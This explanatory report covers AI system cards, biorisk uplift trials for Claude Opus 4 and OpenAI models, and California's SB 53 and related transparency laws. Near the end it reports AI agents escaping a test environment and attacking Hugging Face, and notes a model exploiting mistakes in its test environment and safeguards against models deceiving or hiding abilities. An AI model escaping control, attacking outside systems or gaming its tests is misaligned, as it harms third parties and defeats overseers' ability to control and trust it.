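Two months later, OpenAI published the *Deep research System Card* (2025), which covers a tool that investigates a question on the internet in many steps and writes a report. OpenAI rated the tool Medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the highest rating at which its rules allowed release. But it also wrote that several of its biology tests indicated its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known threats, and that it expected them to be able to do so soon. OpenAI had previously said its models could not help novices, and it changed this assessment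 without any published trial in which novices did laboratory work.

### The Claude Opus 4 trial

In its system card for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, both released in May 2025, Anthropic reported a trial with human participants. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed and its research tools and longer reasoning mode available. Anthropic found the participants through two contracting firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

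| Group | Average score | Gain over control | Reported multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 17 points | 1.70× |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 38 points | 2.53× |

Under the limits Anthropic had set, an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Claude Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was below the lower limit, but Anthropic considered the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3", meaning that the model might need the stronger safeguards.

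Every participant's plan, with or without Claude, contained critical failures. The groups were also small enough that one unusually good or bad plan among eight can move an average by several points. In its account of the trial, Anthropic does not say whether it assigned people to the groups at random or whether Deloitte's graders knew who had used Claude. In its 2024 study, OpenAI randomised participants and hid their group from the graders.

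Anthropic did not rely on the trial alone. It distinguished "rule-out" tests, where a poor score shows that a model is safely below a threshold, from more demanding "rule-in" tests, where a good score shows that the model has crossed it. Most of its tests were of the rule-out kind, and for Claude Opus 4 they gave a mixed picture:

- On two long virology exercises, where below 50% would count towards ruling the threshold out and above 80% towards ruling it in, the model scored 83% and 72%. These were its results over five attempts.
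- On a multiple-choice virology test, it beat the experts' average of 22.1%, but so had Anthropic's previous model, so the result was no longer much use for ruling anything out.
- On 33 questions about biological weapons, it did better than experts on 17, far short of the 27 that Anthropic had set as its threshold and one fewer than its predecessor.
- Deloitte's biosecurity specialists spent three days questioning the model. They found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, along with errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

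The 33 questions alone would have suggested that the model was safe, while the 83% alone would have suggested that it had passed the threshold. Anthropic drew neither conclusion. It wrote that "we cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks for Claude Opus 4" and said in the same passage that it had not determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, sounded less guarded in an interview with TIME. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* quotes him as saying, of attempts to make a dangerous virus, that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

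### Why a multiple needs its baseline

Anthropic expressed both of its limits mainly as multiples, or relative uplift. The same scores also give an absolute uplift:

- relative uplift = score with the model ÷ score without it
- absolute uplift = score with the model − score without it

A model can raise a success rate by a large multiple but only a few percentage points, or by many percentage points but a small multiple. If 1,000 people attempt a task and a model multiplies their success rate by 2.5, it adds 15 successes when 1% would have succeeded anyway and 375 when 25% would have. A gain of 38 percentage points multiplies the success rate by 20 when the baseline is 2%, but by only about 1.6 when it is 60%. A reader who knows only the multiple therefore learns very little about the danger.

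A high baseline also limits how large the multiple can be. If nobody can score above 100%, a control group at 25% allows a multiple of at most 4, and Anthropic's upper limit of 5 would require a score of 125%. Ho and Berg (2025) pointed this out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. They acknowledged that the scale might go above 100%, but Anthropic did not say whether it does. The company also gave an alternative upper limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 points, it is also impossible from a baseline of 25%. If it means a score of 80%, it amounts to a multiple of 3.2. Anthropic does not specify in the card which meaning it intended, although the two set very different standards.

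The control group's score is also uncertain. With the Claude Opus 4 score held at 63%, a control score of 38%, the top of its stated margin, gives a multiple of 1.7, the same as Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4. A control score of 12%, the bottom of the margin, gives 5.3, which is above the limit for significant additional risk. Anthropic does not say what its margins measure, so these figures are not a proper confidence interval, but they show that the performance of a few people without Claude affected the result as much as anything Claude did.

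A rubric score also differs from a probability of success. A plan with 63% of the points could still fail completely because of one mistake, and the critical failures suggest that these plans would have. OpenAI's 2024 rubric partly addressed this by giving no points for steps that depended on a preliminary step the participant had missed. Changing a rubric can change the uplift multiple too. Anthropic mentioned that Deloitte had updated its rubric since the previous round, and that under the new version, the uplift from the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 was 1.53.

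### How "cannot rule out" works

Anthropic's decision is consistent with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which puts the burden on the company to show that a model does not need the higher standard. According to *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic must apply that standard if a model reaches a threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Inconclusive evidence therefore has the same practical effect as a positive finding.

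The reasoning is easiest to see as a comparison of costs. Let p be the chance that a model really does give novices dangerous help, H the harm that safeguards would then prevent, and C the cost of the safeguards. Applying them makes sense when

p × H > C

If H is the harm of a pandemic, the inequality can hold even when p is small. This is a simplification, and neither company published values for the three quantities in its card. But it explains why a company can reasonably act without knowing whether its model has crossed a threshold.

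The ASL-3 protections were a fairly small burden to add, which made the decision to use them easier. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had started work on them before any model needed them. The main addition was a set of classifiers that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers require a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes block legitimate questions. The standard also includes more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One of them limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which makes it harder to copy something as large as a model unnoticed. Anthropic kept the option of relaxing the protections if it later concluded that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold.

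In the card's tests with plainly harmful requests on many subjects, Claude Opus 4 gave harmful answers slightly more often than its predecessor, partly because it was better at biology. When Anthropic reran the biology requests with the ASL-3 protections on, the protections blocked every harmful answer. But these requests were simple, and the protections are mainly meant to stop determined people who attack them repeatedly.

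A company's statement that it "cannot rule out" a danger doesn't show how large the risk is. The company may say this because its model is very capable or because its tests are poor, and readers can't tell which from the wording. The company also decides how much doubt is enough to say it. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology exercises, within the range that Anthropic said called for further evaluation. Anthropic still ruled out that the model had reached the threshold, citing a smaller uplift and the judgement of the red teamers, even though the uplift trial used an earlier version that was probably less capable than the released one.

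By November 2025, Anthropic was also finding it hard to rule out the next threshold, which concerned help for state weapons programmes. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a trial in which the model helped experts considerably more than earlier models had. Participants scored higher and made fewer critical errors, but still made enough that their protocols would not have worked. Anthropic determined that the model had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling it out was "less clear for Claude Opus 4.5 than we would like". Doubt about a threshold had led Anthropic to add new safeguards in May, but in November it judged that there was not enough doubt to do so again.

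### OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High

In June 2025, OpenAI warned that it expected its coming models to reach High in biology (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*). A month later it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the launch as High and turned on the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* explains that the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the product could "meaningfully help a novice" to cause severe biological harm, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

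In August, OpenAI used almost the same sentence in *GPT-5*, the card for its new flagship. OpenAI said it would act as though gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, met its definition of High. It did not announce that the model actually met that definition, a qualification missed by headlines about models that "could help make bioweapons".

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company could not be sure that ChatGPT agent would enable a novice to do severe harm, but that releasing it without strong protections would have been "deeply irresponsible", according to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025). The protections included refusals and a system that flagged suspicious requests for expert review.

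*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed the rating as a significant step. It drew attention to OpenAI's view that developing a successful weapon would probably take repeated questions over weeks or longer. If so, monitoring accounts over time could catch a person whose individual questions all looked harmless. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, also carried out biological evaluations and red teaming of the product, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*.

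So within three months the two companies had arrived at much the same position, but the evidence they had published for it differed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, compared seven developers, and its *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic with a trial of uplift in people. OpenAI had run such studies for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so its entry of "None" makes sense only for its more recent models. Trials with people are expensive and expose each new set of participants to dangerous information, a concern that OpenAI had raised in 2024. But automated tests cannot replace these trials if the threshold is about what a novice can do.

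### Epoch AI's criticism and the case for precaution

Ho and Berg examined the biological tests of eight AI companies in June 2025, shortly after the release of Claude Opus 4. About 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's were benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that a computer can mark. In about two years, models had gone from below expert level to near the top of most public benchmarks. They thought a low score was good evidence of low risk, but a high score was ambiguous because the questions leave out much of the real task. For example, one benchmark tests whether a model can find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, but someone with bad intentions could look up the correct protocol.

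They were more impressed by the virology test that Claude Opus 4 had passed, because it focuses on practical problems whose answers are hard to find online. But they doubted that anyone could infer uplift from a multiple-choice score.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that anyone can download and modify, describes another test that every model seemed to pass. On long-form biology questions, OpenAI found that versions of its models trained not to refuse, and the rival models, all seemed able to put together relevant information on every stage of creating a threat. An older OpenAI model marked the answers, after a biosecurity expert had checked its agreement with human judgement. The comparison was uneven because OpenAI's models could search the web, but the Chinese models from Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek could not.

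Ho and Berg could not tell what most of the remaining tests measured. Anthropic had not published the rubric for its acquisition trial or explained where its two limits came from. Some secrecy is justified, but Anthropic also left out the maximum possible score, which would not help an attacker. Ho and Berg also noted that companies have a reason to test lightly, because a worrying result brings extra work and restrictions. Since each company uses its own private tests, nobody could say how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial, although Ho and Berg considered it about as capable as the model Anthropic tested.

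Sceptics also make the more basic objection that knowledge was never the main obstacle. Making a weapon takes manual skill, which comes with practice, and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to obtain without attracting attention. Tests that use written plans and multiple-choice questions barely measure either. Ho and Berg thought the objection had some force but that sceptics might exaggerate it, because virologists do not generally treat manual skill as the decisive barrier and many people already have access to laboratories. They concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still "largely justified" in applying ASL-3. They too thought the risk was hard to rule out, given how little the tests could establish.

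In September 2025, Anthropic explained its concern in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* It described the risk as low in probability but high in impact, and said its staff disagreed about how large the risk was. It acted anyway because a virus can spread far beyond the site of an attack, and because cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have lowered the material barriers. A model can also answer a beginner's question when a procedure goes wrong, which a website cannot do.

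Anthropic had a little evidence on manual skill from a 2024 pilot, in which eight people worked in a real laboratory, some using Claude and some using only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people think. It also acknowledged that the protocols were fairly basic, and eight people are too few to show much about uplift in either direction. The company was by then co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study.

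### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks chosen to model the practical work that concerns biosecurity specialists. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other could use the internet but not AI models. The main outcome was completing the core series of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group did.

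The 153 participants were divided about equally, so those percentages amount to four people and five. The trial therefore gives no sign that the models enabled novices to do the whole job, but when almost everyone fails, only a very large effect would be visible. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of the separate tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a moderate hindrance, no effect, and more than a doubling. Because they made this estimate after the trial and it was not the main outcome, it deserves less weight than the result of a test planned in advance.

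The figure of 1.4 is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 2.53, because Hong and colleagues compared success at physical tasks and Anthropic compared marks for written plans. Still, the difference fits the sceptics' prediction that much of a model's advantage in written work disappears in the laboratory. The low completion rates also count against the hopeful reading of Anthropic's pilot, since beginners may cope well with basic protocols and still fail to complete a long piece of work.

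The trial is the most relevant evidence for the decisions of 2025, because it used models of the same generation as Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent. It supports the companies' refusal to claim that their models had definitely crossed the threshold. It doesn't show that the safeguards were a mistake, since the interval is compatible with a real gain and the companies had to decide before the trial's result was available. The result came nine months after the release of Claude Opus 4, when Anthropic had already released a more capable successor. Ho and Berg had suggested running laboratory studies on a regular schedule, perhaps every six months, instead of for each new model. Even then, a developer will usually have to decide on a release using laboratory evidence about an older model.

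## 2025 and 2026: Missing cards and the first legal duties to publish

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish their doubts about Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent. No law then required developers to issue a system card, and in the same year Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a major model without one.

All three companies had made promises about transparency. Google and OpenAI had joined the White House commitments of July 2023. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, all three signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to be publicly transparent about how they applied them. Under the Seoul commitments, companies could withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. The commitments set no deadline for publishing after a release.

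### Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card three weeks later, on 16 April. Google said that the March version was experimental and that it planned to publish the documentation once the model was generally available. It also said it had already run safety tests and red teaming, but people outside the company who used the model during those three weeks could not check that claim.

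Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that the delay led British lawmakers to question Google about its public commitments. In August, 60 of them signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul promise. Google said it was meeting its commitments. Stanford HAI also notes that Meta, another Seoul signatory, released no technical report for Llama 4, its main model that spring.

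OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. It later added that the model was no more intelligent than o3, which had a card. The narrow wording of the White House commitments supported that position. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that cards were voluntary, so each company could decide when to publish one. Others argued that GPT-4.1's improved performance was itself a reason to report on its safety. In May, OpenAI published the model's test scores for a few kinds of behaviour on a new web page, but they did not explain the release decision.

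xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card on 20 August, six weeks later. It had advertised Grok 4 as the most intelligent model in the world, so it could hardly claim that the model was behind the frontier. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but at that point nobody outside could see the results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the launch reckless, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI objected that it was unclear what safety training xAI had done. Both worked for competitors, and Barak's employer had released GPT-4.1 without a card three months earlier. Their complaint was still correct on the facts.

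These cases differ in seriousness. Going three weeks without a card for a company's most capable model to date is riskier than never publishing one for a model weaker than one already documented. But in each case the company decided for itself whether a card was due, using words such as "experimental" and "frontier" that it could define as it liked.

### California's SB 53

California was the first American state to replace those decisions with a legal duty. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2025) describes SB 53 as the state's second major attempt to oversee frontier models, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

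The act (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes any later training that the developer adds to an existing model. For example, if a company adds 2 × 10^25 operations to a model that took 9 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the act applies. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

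Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or at the moment it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The basic report is undemanding. It gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, made under its own safety framework
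- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
- the other steps it took to follow the framework for that model.

A developer can include all this in a system card or model card, which then counts as the transparency report. In effect, California made it compulsory to publish part of a document that companies had invented.

The act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping the control of its developer or user. Risks from information available elsewhere in much the same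 form do not count. A developer could now argue that the act does not require its report to include a finding like the one in the GPT-4 card, about faster access to public information, although it might still have to report that a model helps people apply that information.

The act also requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. This makes frameworks such as OpenAI's legally binding, but each company still chooses its own thresholds and tests. The act does not require an independent audit. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties and report how far they were involved with each model, but it can comply by reporting no involvement.

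An analysis for a committee of the California State Assembly called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to make developers safe and accountable. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation thought it too light, and argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a national law should let agencies set minimum safety standards and hold companies to them. A company with a weak framework can satisfy SB 53 by following that framework and reporting on it honestly.

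### False statements, redactions and penalties

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also bans large developers from misleading anyone about their compliance with their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Without this exemption, a company might avoid estimating an uncertain risk, because later evidence could prove the estimate wrong.

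Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and they must keep the unredacted version for five years. The GPT-4 technical report did not explain its omissions item by item. Readers should now get at least a general explanation of redactions in documents the act requires, though a company that writes a brief summary may have nothing to redact.

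Large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if they fail to publish a required document, make a banned statement, fail to report a serious incident, or break their own framework. Smaller developers also have a duty to publish, but the penalty clause does not cover them. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms that private citizens cannot sue a developer for breaking the reporting rules.

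A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. The fine alone would not deter a company that expected to gain more by releasing a model early. But the company could lose more than the fine in business from customers and government contracts if it were publicly found to have lied about catastrophic risk.

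To bring such a case, the Attorney General would need to know what happened inside the company. Employees responsible for assessing or managing serious safety incidents can tell the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the act, and the act bars the employer from retaliating.

### Whether the act would have covered the 2025 releases

SB 53 would weaken Google's argument about experimental versions. Under the act, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, whatever it calls the version, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Google could have argued that its March release was mainly for evaluation, but that would be hard to maintain because ordinary customers used the version for their own work.

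OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 would be harder for outsiders to assess. The legal test is the amount of computing, not whether another model is more capable, and OpenAI does not publish GPT-4.1's total. If that total was below 10^26, no report would have been due. Under the act, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions each year and consider whether outsiders can verify which models they cover. For now, a reader who finds no card may be unable to tell whether the company has broken the law or is exempt from it.

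Grok 4's six-week gap would be a clear violation if the model exceeded the computing threshold, because disclosures are due on the day of release. The duty is less clear for changes to existing models, because the act does not define "substantially modified" and each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides which changes require new disclosures. Companies therefore keep some of the discretion they used in 2025.

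### The European code and New York's act

In the European Union, by contrast, the main reader of the report is a regulator. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with extra duties for the most capable models. The law presumes that a model belongs in that group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the act's duties. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

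Under that chapter, a company must give a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, though a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to send the full one. The report must describe the model and the risk assessment, include reports from external evaluators, justify the company's decision that the risks are acceptable, and identify conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Such a report would come closer than the GPT-4 card did to explaining why a company released a model.

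The public may see very little of this report. A signatory must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, the code's term for large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons. The company can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. The company may redact the version it gives the AI Office only where national security law requires it.

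Europe's maximum fine is also much larger. From August 2026, the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version went further than SB 53. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, it would have required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that dropped the release ban and brought the text much closer to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish their safety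 frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The federal government also opposes the state laws. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Under one of its clauses, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could remove the reporting duties even if California kept the law.

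### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, along with its system card. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) was the first in which OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity. It did so as a precaution, as it had for biology in 2025.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had then failed to follow its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the framework called for special safeguards for models with High cybersecurity capability, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

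OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had used the system card to clarify it. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, citing indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

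The critics disputed both parts of that answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the framework ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks independently.

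The card partly supports the critics. OpenAI wrote in it that the model's results in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Those results do not establish that the model could work independently for long periods on other tasks, so OpenAI did not contradict itself outright. But OpenAI had assumed the model had High cybersecurity capability because it could not rule that out. It could not measure long-range autonomy reliably either, yet it accepted indirect evidence that the model lacked it, and so avoided a further set of safeguards.

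SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements, such as a claim in a card that the company followed its framework, but not a failure to follow the framework, which is a separate violation. If a court found that the framework plainly required the extra safeguards, OpenAI's sincere belief in another reading might protect it from liability for its statements, but not for failing to apply the safeguards. If the framework was ambiguous, the court would first have to decide what OpenAI had promised. Companies therefore have a reason to write their frameworks more precisely, and also to promise less.

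A representative of Attorney General Rob Bonta told Nolan that the department was committed to enforcing state laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that Bonta said a week later that his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight programme. No penalty or court ruling over the release is publicly known, so the meaning of a developer's duty to comply with its own framework remains untested.

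Even without a ruling, the dispute went further than the arguments over Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Critics could compare a published card with a published framework and identify a specific promise they believed OpenAI had broken, and OpenAI had to answer in terms of the law. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the act requires so little of companies.

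### Public cards and private filings

Some of the reports that SB 53 requires go only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office, normally within 15 days. These filings and employees' reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the office will publish an anonymised, aggregate account of incidents each year.

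There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. An incident report may describe a weakness that the company has not yet fixed, and an employee may be willing to speak only if colleagues cannot identify the source. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publication alone cannot justify trust in the most capable systems, because many important details are properly confidential and take expertise to interpret. It proposes that independent auditors examine that material, give full reports to company boards and in some cases regulators, and publish redacted versions or summaries, so that the public at least has an independent conclusion.

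The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, is more worried about what the public loses. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, published in April 2026 and based on more than 150 documents about 13 organisations, warned that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on "disclosing information behind closed doors". The public had more information than before on how people use AI and on its possible effects on jobs, but still did not know how common harms and serious incidents were.

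That study covers models' effects after release, so it does not show that system cards themselves have become less informative. But its finding on incidents fits the design of SB 53, which gives the state individual reports and the public a yearly total. It also points to a drawback of private filing that would remain even with good regulators, because customers, journalists and researchers also make decisions about these models and cannot read the reports.

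Legal liability could also make developers more guarded in their public cards. A large developer has to publish only summaries of its risk assessments. Every further detail gives critics and lawyers another statement to test, while leaving it out often has no consequences. A company's lawyers might therefore cut passages like the one where OpenAI admitted that its GPT-4 examples were cherry-picked, or the one where Anthropic described its doubts about Claude Opus 4. But the act penalizes misleading statements, not unflattering ones, so an honest account of a weak test is safer than a confident claim that the test cannot support.

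The GPT-5.3-Codex card does not yet show the chilling effect that this argument predicts. It came out under the new law, and OpenAI still listed the model's result on each of 15 simulated attacks and described how the model had exploited mistakes in the test environment. OpenAI also said that the section on cybersecurity safeguards was a public summary of a fuller internal report, which contained details that might help attackers. One card cannot settle the question, especially since companies had little experience of the law when OpenAI wrote it. Comparing several years of cards from the same developer would be a better test.

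The pressure to be guarded may come more from general consumer law than from SB 53. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its AI agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state claims, among other things, that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), it wants court orders, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. SB 53 does not displace other laws, so a developer that has published a compliant card can still face such a claim.

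The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including technical and independent reports, and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major developer had found. No court has tested the allegations.

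Even the investigators may not have received much detail. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes a passage from the complaint that was reported by the news site CyberScoop. According to that passage, OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of messages. A private filing improves on a public card only if the regulator can insist on a full answer.

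The attack also exposed a gap in the timing of SB 53's public reports, because developers must publish a transparency report when they make a model available to others, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models in OpenAI's own tests. The incident may not have met the act's definition of a critical safety incident either, which in cases of lost control requires death or bodily injury. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to break into other organisations' systems. Monitoring would help a company notice such an attack sooner, but the public would learn of it only if the amendment also required the company to publish what it found.

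## 2026: Biological findings move from novices to experts

By the start of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI already treated their best models as possibly able to help novices with known biological weapons, and had added the safeguards their frameworks required. Another high score on a novice test would therefore have changed little. The next decision depended on each company's next threshold, which concerned people with expertise and weapons that do not yet exist.

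Whether a model can help specialists develop new weapons is much harder to test than whether it can help novices make known ones. Specialists start from a high baseline, which limits the uplift that a trial can show. Graders have no known steps against which to check a plan for a new weapon, and nobody can responsibly build the weapon to find out whether it works. Few people are qualified to judge the answers. The companies have therefore relied on the opinions of small groups of experts and on harmless tasks that call for similar skills.

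### The thresholds for known and novel weapons

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold is worded almost the same as the one the company considered for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The threshold covers weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", according to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the company's definitions.

CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, described the threat as moderately resourced groups, including expert-backed teams, using weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. It called this "an inherently uncertain threat model". By the end of May, Anthropic had reworded the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of companies' published terms, explains that a model now reaches CB-2 only if it could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development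 of such a weapon.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches the Critical level in biology if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It also reaches that level if, when connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole process of engineering or synthesising a regulated or new threat without human intervention.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help makes possible |
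|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | A novice | Severe biological harm |
| Anthropic: CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Known weapons |
| Anthropic: CB-2, earlier wording | Threat actors such as expert-backed teams | Novel weapons |
| Anthropic: CB-2, revised wording | A team for which the model replaces scarce specialists | Novel weapons, from start to finish |
| OpenAI: Critical | An expert, or no human at all | A highly dangerous new threat, or the full process of making a regulated or new one |

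### From Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5

In the February report, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet give well-resourced actors any help in producing novel weapons. It also judged that the model could not give novices enough help to develop one.

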